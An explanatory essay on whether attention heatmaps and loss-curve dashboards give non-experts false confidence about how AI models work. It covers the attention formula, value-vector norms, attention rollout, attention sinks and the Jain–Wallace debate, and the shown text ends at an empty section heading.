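# Do Attention Heatmaps and Training Dashboards Mislead Non-Experts About AI Models?

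## What the displays show and what it means to be misled by them

An attention heatmap colours the words of a text, or the regions of an image, by their attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that a machine-learning model computes while it processes the input. A training dashboard shows live charts while a model is learning. Its main chart is usually the loss curve, which plots how wrong the model's predictions are against the number of training steps. Both displays reduce a very large computation to something a person can take in at a glance, and both now reach people with no training in machine learning. Testing whether the displays leave people more confident than their understanding warrants takes a different kind of experiment from testing how much they reveal about a model.

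Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, give a typical example of a heatmap. They trained a model to rate film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and it scored one review at 0.01. The heatmap for that review highlighted "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace then found a quite different set of attention weights, which highlighted "was" instead, and when they put those weights into the same model, the score stayed at 0.01. The unchanged score casts doubt on the idea that the model rated the review low because of "waste". A newcomer would naturally draw that conclusion from the first heatmap, and Jain and Wallace call it tempting. Other researchers dispute how much the result proves.

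In a hobby experiment described in *Running nanoGPT on a MacBook M2 to generate terrible Shakespeare* (February 2023), the programmer Simon Willison trained a very small language model on his laptop and plotted its loss curve. The loss fell unevenly from above 10 to about 3.5 after 3,719 steps. An overnight run with the same settings took 142,862 steps to reach 2.18, so nearly all of the fall came at the start. A newcomer who saw that steep drop and long flat tail would probably conclude that the model had learned to write Shakespeare and had more or less finished training. Willison printed some output from a run he stopped at a loss of 3.25 and called it "utter rubbish", although it had speakers' names, line breaks and the phrase "thou wert".

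Hobbyists like Willison are one audience. The software he installed included a client for Weights & Biases, a widely used dashboard service. In June 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the training code Willison ran, said that anyone can now ask an AI coding tool for explainers, visualizers and project-specific dashboards (quoted in Willison, 2026). Students meet loss curves in courses such as Hugging Face's *Understanding Learning Curves*. Clinicians can read about them in *learning curve machine learning* on Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, and they see heatmaps when a model classifies a scan. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) says that clinicians typically want explanations of individual diagnoses. Managers and auditors mostly see both kinds of display second-hand, in reports and demonstrations by the people who built the model.

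### Where attention weights come from

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises every vector. Attention is the step in a layer that moves information between positions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer, the design behind most current language models, around one formula for this step:

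softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V stand for queries, keys and values. The model computes one vector of each kind for every token, using matrices that it learned in training. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query number by number with the key of each token it can attend to and adds up the products, which gives one score per key. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, because very large scores would leave almost no signal to learn from in training. The softmax function then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are all positive and sum to 1. These are the attention weights. Finally, the model multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

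Suppose the text is "The film dragged", d is 4, and the model is updating "dragged". The products are 0 for "The", 2 for "film" and 4 for "dragged". Dividing by √4 gives scores of 0, 1 and 2. Raising e to those powers gives 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which total 11.11, and dividing by the total gives weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. A heatmap would colour "dragged" strongly, "film" faintly and "The" hardly at all. Each extra point of score multiplies a weight by 2.72, so evenly spaced scores give unevenly spaced weights. The heatmap does not show the value vectors, which hold the content that the model mixes.

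A transformer also repeats this calculation many times. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run the formula in parallel with different learned matrices. In the model of Vaswani and colleagues, the half that processes the input had six layers of eight heads, so a ten-token sentence produced 48 grids of 100 weights, or 4,800 numbers. Anyone who draws a single row of coloured words from such a model has to pick a head or take an average. Jain and Wallace did not have to make that choice, because the film-review model was of an older, recurrent type with only one attention step. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and printed examples of heads that appeared to follow the grammar of a sentence.

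### What a loss curve measures

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it assigned probability p to the token that came next, its loss at that position is −ln p. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.61 for 0.01. A language model's training dashboard normally shows the average loss over many positions, called the cross-entropy loss.

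Willison's model used the vocabulary of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, which has 50,257 tokens. An even guess among that many tokens has a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.82, and the first loss in his log is 10.83. A loss of 3.5 is equivalent to an even guess among 33 tokens. So the model had gone from guessing evenly among all the tokens to roughly a choice among 33, which is a large improvement but still a long way from writing a coherent speech.

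It also matters which text the loss is measured on. Training loss is measured on the text that the model is adjusted to fit, and validation loss on text held back from training. Willison's software divided the Shakespeare file into 301,966 tokens for training and 36,059 for validation. A model can lower its training loss by memorising, which does little for text it has never processed. Each of Willison's steps used eight passages of 64 tokens, so the model went through its training text about 240 times during the overnight run. The final figure of 2.18 is a training loss, so a reader can't tell from it alone whether the model was memorising or learning something more general.

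Beginners learn simple rules for comparing the two curves. In *Learning Curves*, Wang tells students at Imperial College London that two high losses mean underfitting, a low training loss with a high validation loss means overfitting, and two low losses are "Just right!". Google's introductory course teaches that a test loss that diverges from the training loss probably means overfitting. These rules are sound, but they don't define what counts as a low loss or how wide a gap is too wide.

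Two hobbyists' descriptions of small Shakespeare models show how differently similar losses can be interpreted. The model card for *NanoGPT* reports a training loss of 1.12 and a validation loss of 1.48, calls the gap small, and concludes that the model "learned generalizable patterns, not just memorized lines". Sup computer's *Model Card — shakespeare-nanogpt-1 (v1)* reports a marginally better validation loss of 1.46 for a similar model, but describes it as "locally plausible, globally nonsense" and says it overfits. (Both models predict single characters, so their losses are not comparable with Willison's.) Both descriptions could be true, since a model may learn patterns of spelling and layout that carry over to new text without being able to produce a sensible scene. But someone who read only the *NanoGPT* card would get a far more favourable impression of what a loss near 1.5 means.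 That card also states that some attention heads track characters' names and others track metre and rhythm, which no loss value could establish.

### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

People easily confuse attention weights with feature attribution, a family of methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction. Some delete a word and record how much the output changes, while others calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in the word's vector. Scores drawn over an image form a saliency map. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It averages the difference a feature makes when it is added to different combinations of the other features.

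Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, explain that attribution methods typically take in the whole path from the input to the final output, whereas an attention weight belongs to one point along that path. By that point, the vector at a given position may already contain information from other words. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, also cite a proof that attention weights are not Shapley values, the quantities that the attribution method SHAP estimates. Attribution has faults too. Bastings and Filippova point out that deleting a word leaves an input unlike anything in the training data, which may itself change the output. On a screen, though, both kinds of score appear as coloured words, and a viewer can't tell which calculation produced them.

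An explanation produced by any method can be faithful, plausible or both, and people often confuse the two qualities. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to humans. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will mistake it for the model's actual reasoning and act on it, which they suggest may be the worst case. The highlighted "waste" is a very plausible explanation, and Jain and Wallace object only to its faithfulness.

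People's success with a display does not prove that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented heatmap that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the heatmaps that highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked. Asking people whether an explanation looks right doesn't test faithfulness either, because it measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness. This remains difficult because, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

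Loss curves fit this vocabulary less well. A validation loss is by definition an average, so there is little about it that could be unfaithful. The risk is that readers will draw the wrong conclusion from that average about what the model can do.

### False understanding

Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand a model, and tested understanding is how well they can predict its output or diagnose its faults. False understanding is the excess of perceived over tested understanding. To show that a display produces it, a researcher has to show both that the display represents the model poorly and that it raises people's confidence beyond their tested understanding. Neither is enough alone, because people may ignore an unfaithful heatmap, and a rise in confidence may be justified if the display has taught them something. The study also needs a comparison group who did not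 see the display, because people tend to overrate their grasp of how things work anyway, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

Many experiments measure only viewers' confidence. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants viewed model visualizations with and without an AI-written explanation. The explanations raised perceived understanding by an estimated 0.35 and perceived trust by 0.26. Ratings alone cannot show whether those gains reflect real learning or false understanding.

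Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, measured both how well people could predict a program's output and how predictable they felt it was. They showed 200 people 20 predictions by a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Some participants also saw how much each word counted, either as a heatmap or as a bar chart of the same numbers. Everyone then guessed the program's output for new sentences and rated how predictable it was. People who saw heatmaps rated the program as more predictable than people who saw bar charts did, but the format made no significant difference to how often they guessed correctly. When the researchers added random noise to the program, people guessed correctly less often, but their ratings didn't fall. Across all participants, the simple correlation between felt and actual ability to predict was close to zero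 (0.05), though a more flexible analysis found that higher ratings went with moderately better guessing.

This experiment is close to the right one, but it does not show that heatmaps mislead. The program works by adding up word scores, so its heatmaps were faithful by design. Schuff and colleagues also cannot tell whether the heatmaps raised people's confidence or the bar charts lowered it. The heatmaps made the program feel more predictable than the bar charts did, but they were also associated with lower trust in it, which is a reason to treat trust and perceived understanding separately.

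A faithful display can still mislead viewers who use it to answer a question it doesn't cover. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit, using SHAP scores and two other kinds of explanation. Participants mostly read the displayed information correctly. When they wanted information that the display did not contain, they often made up an assumption about how it worked and reasoned from that, without noticing. A SHAP score measures how much a feature counted in one decision, but it is easy to misread as showing whether an applicant should raise or lower that feature to get a better result. The researchers then gave participants a dashboard with additional explanations, but it did not reliably correct the mistakes.

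## Why an attention weight does not measure a word's influence

A heatmap shows attention weights, which the model computes partway through making a prediction. The model then multiplies each weight by a value vector, adds the result to the output of other attention heads, and passes the total through more layers. A word can gain or lose influence at each of these steps, so a strongly coloured word may have affected the prediction much less than a faint one.

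### The length of the value vector

Suppose one head gives three words weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1, 1 and 5. (A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) Multiplying each weight by the matching length gives contributions of 0.06, 0.3 and 0.5, so the words rank in the opposite order to the one the heatmap shows.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed this way of measuring contributions in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They rewrote the attention formula as a sum with one term for each word, αf(x), where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the value vector multiplied by another learned matrix. They then compared the lengths of these terms instead of the weights alone.

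They tried the method on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that the marker separating paragraphs in BERT's input receives very large attention weights, although changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by showing that the marker's vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. BERT also has shorter vectors for common words. The correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, but between rarity and attention weight it was only 0.06. BERT therefore reduces the influence of words like "the" mainly through the vectors, which a heatmap leaves out.

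The worked example exaggerates the usual problem. Its longest vector is 50 times the length of its shortest, whereas vector lengths in BERT were typically within about 22% of the average, and even in the most variable head the longest was about 13 times the shortest. For ordinary words, weight and length had almost no correlation (−0.06). Heatmaps of BERT are therefore most misleading about separators and punctuation, and they are likely to rank two ordinary words in the wrong order mainly when the words' weights are fairly close.

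Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the method on a German-to-English translation model. They matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight, or to the one with the longest weighted vector, and compared the matches with a reference set. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with weighted vectors. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so even weighted vectors were wrong more often than right. Length also doesn't measure direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the model adds them.

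### Mixing across layers

Bastings and Filippova pointed out that the vector at a position may already contain information from other words. Suppose that, in the first layer, position B takes 80% of its content from A and keeps 20% of its own. In the second layer, the output gives 90% of its attention to B and 10% to C, which still contains only its own word. Then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the output traces back to A, 18% to B and 10% to C. A heatmap of the second layer would colour B strongly and leave A blank.

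In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the original words. One of them, attention rollout, multiplies the weights along each route through the layers, then adds the products for routes that lead to the same word. A transformer also adds attention's output to the vector already at a position, so some of the old content stays there. Rollout accounts for this direct path around attention by assuming that the path and attention each supply half of the new vector.

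That assumption can change which word ranks higher. If B's attention weight for A is 80%, and half of B's vector comes from the direct path, A's share of B falls to 40%. B's share of the output falls from 90% to 45% for the same reason. Rollout then attributes only 18% of the output to A and 27% to B, with most of the rest coming from the output position's own word. This reverses the first calculation, which ranked A above B. The real proportions depend on the lengths of the vectors and need not be half and half.

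Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow between each word and the output. A route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe, so A's score would be 0.4, the smaller of 0.45 and 0.4. The method scores each word separately, and the scores need not sum to 1.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. To estimate each word's importance, they blanked it out and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, raw attention weights correlated with these scores at 0.29, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the first layer, where each position still holds its own word, the raw weights reached 0.69. Rollout and flow improved only slightly on raw attention in DistilBERT, a larger model that already had general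 language training. For that model, Abnar and Zuidema used gradients for comparison, which are attribution scores based on tiny changes to a word's vector. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Both methods still leave out the value vectors and everything that happens between one attention step and the next. In the models behind most chatbots, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases both methods towards the start of the text. *AtMan* (2023) reports that rollout distorted the results for a model that combined images with text by concentrating attention on the last two patches of the image. The computation flow requires also grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling a text multiplies it by 16.

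Rollout also produces the same map whichever answer the viewer wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that it estimates how much each image patch contributes to the classifier's input, regardless of which class scores highest. If a model rated a part as probably scratched but possibly dented, rollout could not show which patches favoured "scratched". Researchers who still use rollout tend to make narrower claims about it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) says it describes how information spreads through attention, and explicitly not how the model's vectors change.

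### Other heads and other routes

The largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models has 126 layers with 128 heads each, or 16,128 heads in total (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). A heatmap of one head omits the other 16,127. Averaging the heads can hide a word that only one of them weights heavily. If one head gives a word a weight of 0.9 and the other 127 heads in its layer give it zero, the average is about 0.007, and the word is nearly invisible on the heatmap even if that one head had a large effect.

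An average also counts every head equally, although some contribute far more than others. Some recent models multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each token. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the gate acts after softmax and leaves the attention weights unchanged. A head can therefore have a vivid heatmap but add almost nothing because its gate is close to 0.

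Each layer also has a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position without using the other positions. Attention and feed-forward blocks both add their output to the existing vector, so the final vector is the original plus everything the blocks have added. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that in the Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks, mainly feed-forward ones, add extreme values to the vectors of a few tokens. Those values persist through most of the model because the middle blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same entries. An attention heatmap does not show these values, although they affect which tokens later heads attend to.

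### Attention sinks

The tokens with extreme values are often attention sinks, which receive large attention weights but contribute little content. The most common sink is the first token, which in many models only marks the start of the text.

Softmax encourages sinks because it makes the weights sum to 1. If three tokens all score −10, each gets a weight of one third, just as it would if all three scored 10. A head with nothing useful to collect must still put its full weight somewhere, and it changes the output least when that weight goes to a token with a short value vector. Barbero and colleagues give an example from Gemma 7B, a Google model. One head in its first layer attends strongly to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. The marker's value vector is the shortest in their example and the apostrophe's is the longest. The head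 therefore makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none anywhere else, although its weights are high in both cases.

Across 170 prompts, Barbero and colleagues found that the first token received an average weight of at least 0.8 in 46% of heads in the smallest Llama 3.1 model (8 billion parameters) and 78% of heads in the largest (405 billion). *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 94% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model and 87% in Mistral 7B met a lower threshold of 0.3.

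Newer models have sinks too, though the pattern varies. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) studied models including several generations of Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. In Qwen3.6, sinks appear and disappear repeatedly from one layer to the next. In GPT-OSS, some layers can attend only to a window of recent tokens, so the first token's weight in those layers drops to zero once that token is outside the window. Someone comparing heatmaps from two neighbouring layers might think the first token had stopped mattering, when the second layer could not attend to it.

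Sinks also make it hard to draw a fair heatmap. If the heatmap includes the first token, every other word looks faint. If the designer leaves that token out and rescales the rest, a word can look important in a head that is doing almost nothing. For example, if a head gave 0.95 to the first token and 0.03 to "waste", the rescaled heatmap would show "waste" at 0.6, because 0.03 is 60% of the remaining 0.05.

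Image models have the same problem. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports sinks on background patches that contain little information. Models that take both text and images can have sinks in both, and *Mind the Spike* (2026) found a link between them. When researchers blocked the route from the text's extreme-valued token to the corresponding image token, the extreme values in the image failed to appear for 75% to 100% of images. Attention weights alone do not show whether a bright patch of background is a harmless sink or a sign that the model is relying on something irrelevant, which matters for clinicians and other non-experts who see heatmaps drawn over pictures. One remedy is to give a vision model spare "register" tokens that correspond to no part of the image, an idea that *BOS Summary* (2026) traces to the discovery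 of these sink-like patterns.

### Why sinks form

Researchers disagree about whether models need sinks and about which parts of a model produce them. Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that at least one simple task requires them. The model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. A one-layer softmax model could avoid a sink only by shrinking the other tokens' value vectors to almost nothing, but it needs those vectors to compute the average. To be accurate, it must give nearly all its weight to the first token whenever there is no trigger. For deeper models, the proof guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at some position. A form of attention whose weights need not sum to 1 can do the task with no weight on the first token. The task is artificial, but Ran-Milo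 points to real heads that switch on and off in a similar way, including one in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code and mostly idle on Wikipedia text.

Barbero and colleagues think sinks protect a model from mixing its tokens too much. Repeated mixing makes the vectors at different positions more alike, and a sink slows this by keeping many heads idle. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through the model if they had also removed the start marker. Small models they trained on passages of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer passages had strong ones. The marker experiment is the weaker evidence, because removing the marker can harm a model in other ways. In one of their small models, trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

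Sun and colleagues are more sceptical that models need sinks. They could suppress either the sinks or the extreme values without making the model worse at predicting text, and they attribute the overlap between the two to how current transformers rescale vectors before each block. Yang and Song also found that sinks can form without extreme values. In one test of Qwen3, extreme values first appeared at layer 6 for all 50 prompts, but a sink had already formed at layer 3 for 10 of them.

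The sink is usually the first token, plausibly because that token can attend only to itself. Its vector therefore stays unmixed with those of other tokens, and Peng and colleagues found that the next feed-forward blocks detect and amplify this difference within two layers. An experiment in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) fits this explanation. When a text repeats a single token, mixing identical vectors changes nothing, so the first position does not stand out. None of the five models tested formed a first-token sink on such a text, but inserting one different token produced strong sinks in three of them.

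Models form sinks in different ways, however. Removing the start marker barely reduced the sinks in Llama 3.1 8B (from 94% of heads to 89%) but almost eliminated them in Mistral 7B (from 87% to 2%). In GPT-2, the sink depends on the signal that encodes each token's position. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) replaced the first position's signal with the second's, and the average weight on the first token fell from 0.56 to 0.02. Erasing the token itself made no difference. They identified three components that create the sink in GPT-2, but other models that lack one or another of these still form sinks. They conclude that there is no universal mechanism, which seems the best reading of the evidence so far. A correction that removes sinks from one model's heatmaps may therefore fail on another's.

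### Models with weaker sinks

Some newer designs let a head contribute nothing without using a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained models with a gate on each head's output. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% on average, and from 83% to 4% in one layer, and the models also performed better. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce the reduction, but their models had only about a million parameters, too few to cast much doubt on the earlier result. A heatmap of a gated model is less cluttered by the first token, but it is not necessarily a better guide to influence, because the gate controls how much each head contributes and the heatmap does not show the gate.

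GPT-OSS instead adds a learned amount to the total that softmax divides by, an approach that *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces to a 2023 proposal to add 1. In the earlier example of "The film dragged", adding 11.11 would double the total and halve the weights, to about 0.05, 0.12 and 0.33. The model discards the other half, as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, so the weights on real tokens no longer have to sum to 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to multiplying all of a head's ordinary weights by the same gate, which leaves their ranking unchanged. A heatmap that sets its darkest colour to the largest weight would therefore look the same whether the head was fully active or nearly off.

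The learned amount does not remove sinks entirely. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-OSS still has sinks and extreme values at the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax tried the same design but left it out of its final model because the first token remained a sink in several heads.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 departs further from the original transformer. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of computing softmax weights over all the earlier tokens. The other 24 layers use gated attention, and a conventional heatmap could cover only those.

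### What the weights do show

Attention weights are the exact proportions in which one head, in one layer, combines the value vectors. When a weight is zero, as it is for later tokens that the model cannot yet use, that head moves no information from that position.

Across many inputs, the weights can also help researchers work out what a head does. Researchers could see the apostrophe head's two modes from its weights, although they needed the value vectors to see that the head did almost nothing in one of them. In Kobayashi and colleagues' translation model, the best layer's weights matched German words to English ones with an error rate of 29.8%, close to the 28.4% of a standard word-matching program.

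Finding out whether a word affected the prediction takes an experiment, such as deleting the word or replacing the attention weights and checking whether the output changes.

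## The dispute over whether attention counts as explanation

The film review that scored 0.01 whether "waste" or "was" had the larger weight came from a much larger set of experiments by Jain and Wallace. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on models that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another.

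Most of these models used a recurrent network called a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. The network carries information forward as it reads, so each word's vector can reflect any other word in the text. A single attention step then averages the vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

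Jain and Wallace compared attention with two attribution scores, gradients and leave-one-out importance. Leave-one-out importance measures how much a model's output changes when one word is deleted. If the model assigns a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and 0.60 without the word "brilliant", that word's score is 0.30. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they calculated the gradients.

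They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two rankings order every pair of words. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none. A τ of 0.37 means they agree on about 68% of pairs. The table gives the average τ for each of the two classes in three datasets.

| Dataset | Recurrent model: attention and gradients | Recurrent model: attention and leave-one-out | Word-by-word model: attention and gradients |
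|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews (negative, positive) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts (baseball, hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Hospital notes (no diabetes, diabetes) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |

The last column is for simpler models that process each word separately before averaging. Agreement is much higher there, which suggests that the recurrent network's mixing causes much of the problem.

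Low values of τ could also come from noise. A long review contains many words that hardly matter, and their order in any ranking is close to random. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise should affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Those two measures agreed better than attention and leave-one-out scores did, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace also accept that attention might pick out the same few top words as the other measures.

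A later paper, *Order in the Court* (2021), compared attention with five attribution methods and, according to Bibal and colleagues, found only slight agreement among any of them. If established methods disagree with one another, a mismatch between attention and one of them is weak evidence against attention as an explanation.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, instead judged attention weights by their effect on the model's own decision. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's answer changed. This test is easier for attention to pass than Jain and Wallace's because it concerns only the vectors that enter the attention step, regardless of which words their content came from. The models sorted questions by topic or predicted reviewers' ratings, with five or ten possible answers.

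Some of the models attended to whole sentences. In 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the answer but removing a random sentence did not. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the answer. Removing the sentence with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but it seldom changed the answer.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention, starting with the largest weight, until the answer flipped. If a ranking reflects importance well, few removals should be enough. They compared attention with a ranking by gradient, which estimates how strongly the decision would respond to a small change in each weight. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between positions, the texts on which the gradient ranking flipped the answer sooner outnumbered those on which the attention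 ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without that mixing, the answer flipped after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. Ranking by the product of attention weight and gradient often did slightly better than ranking by gradient alone, so the weights did contain some information about importance.

### Different weights, same prediction

To test whether the prediction depends on the weights, Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was 0.006 for the "waste" review. They then used an optimiser to search for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and 0.69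 for sets that do not overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. The main exception was hospital notes that indicated diabetes, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis and the model needs to attend to them.

Such different weights can give the same answer if the vectors they weight are similar. In a yes-or-no model, the final layer in effect scores each position's vector, averages the scores using the attention weights, and converts the average to a probability, so an average of −4.6 becomes 0.01. Suppose the recurrent network has spread the review's negative tone so widely that the vector at "waste" scores −4.7 and the vector at "was" scores −4.5. Moving all the weight from "waste" to "was" changes the probability only from 0.009 to 0.011. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), whose work Bastings and Filippova discuss, found that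 the vectors in such models are very similar. When they trained models to keep the vectors more distinct, removing heavily weighted positions flipped decisions more easily.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but rejected the conclusion they drew from their search for alternative heatmaps. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights directly, after training and separately for each text. This bypassed the part of the model that computes the weights, which had been trained together with the rest. Nobody had shown that a model could learn to produce the alternative heatmaps. Jain and Wallace had also conceded that the attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce such weights.

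Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained an adversary, a complete second model meant to match the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. Its training loss was the difference in predictions minus λ times the difference in attention, so a larger λ put more emphasis on changing the weights. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds, and is 1 for a perfect model.

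Such models exist. On IMDb, an adversary whose attention weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on average had an F1 of 0.906, and its predictions differed by only 0.014. At larger differences in attention, the results depended on the dataset. Near the maximum difference, the F1 on IMDb was still 0.888, but on the diabetes notes it fell from about 0.78 to 0.643.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the text-by-text search considerably exaggerated how much the weights can vary. For a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, whereas the trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1. The IMDb figures still support Jain and Wallace more than the reply's title suggests, because a model can learn almost entirely different heatmaps for film reviews while its F1 score falls by less than 0.02.

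They also checked how much attention varies without an adversary, by training eight ordinary models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights barely changed on short film-review sentences but varied widely on hospital notes for patients without diabetes, so it is less impressive that an adversary can find different weights for those notes. This weakens Jain and Wallace's evidence, but it should also worry anyone who relies on a heatmap of such a note, because retraining the same model might produce a different heatmap. Each heatmap could still be accurate about its own model, but neither would reliably show what matters in the note.

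### Whether the learned weights carry information

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether these models needed attention at all by retraining each one with equal weights on every position. F1 barely fell on two datasets, from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts. The researchers dropped both from the rest of the study, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The baseball and hockey posts had given Jain and Wallace some of their lowest correlations, so excluding them removes some of the most striking numbers against attention, but the correlations on film reviews and hospital notes remain.

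For the other datasets, they froze the attention weights from the trained recurrent model and used them in a much simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help the simpler model. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Dataset | Recurrent, learned weights | Recurrent, equal weights | Simple, equal weights | Simple, recurrent model's weights | Simple, adversary's weights |
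|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The borrowed weights helped on every dataset and beat the weights that the simple model learned on its own (0.699 on diabetes, for example). The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. They worked well only on the anaemia notes, where Wiegreffe and Pinter think a few telltale words made it hard to build an adversary that ignored them.

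This is good evidence that the learned weights identify words useful for the task. It does not show that those words caused the recurrent model's prediction, the claim Jain and Wallace disputed. The recurrent model also computes its weights after reading the whole text, so the weights can reveal part of the answer. Bibal and colleagues describe a related problem that Bai and colleagues (2021) found. If someone adds meaningless tokens such as A, B and C to every document, a model may learn to treat one of them like the word "good" and give it a large weight.

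### Whether a second explanation refutes the first

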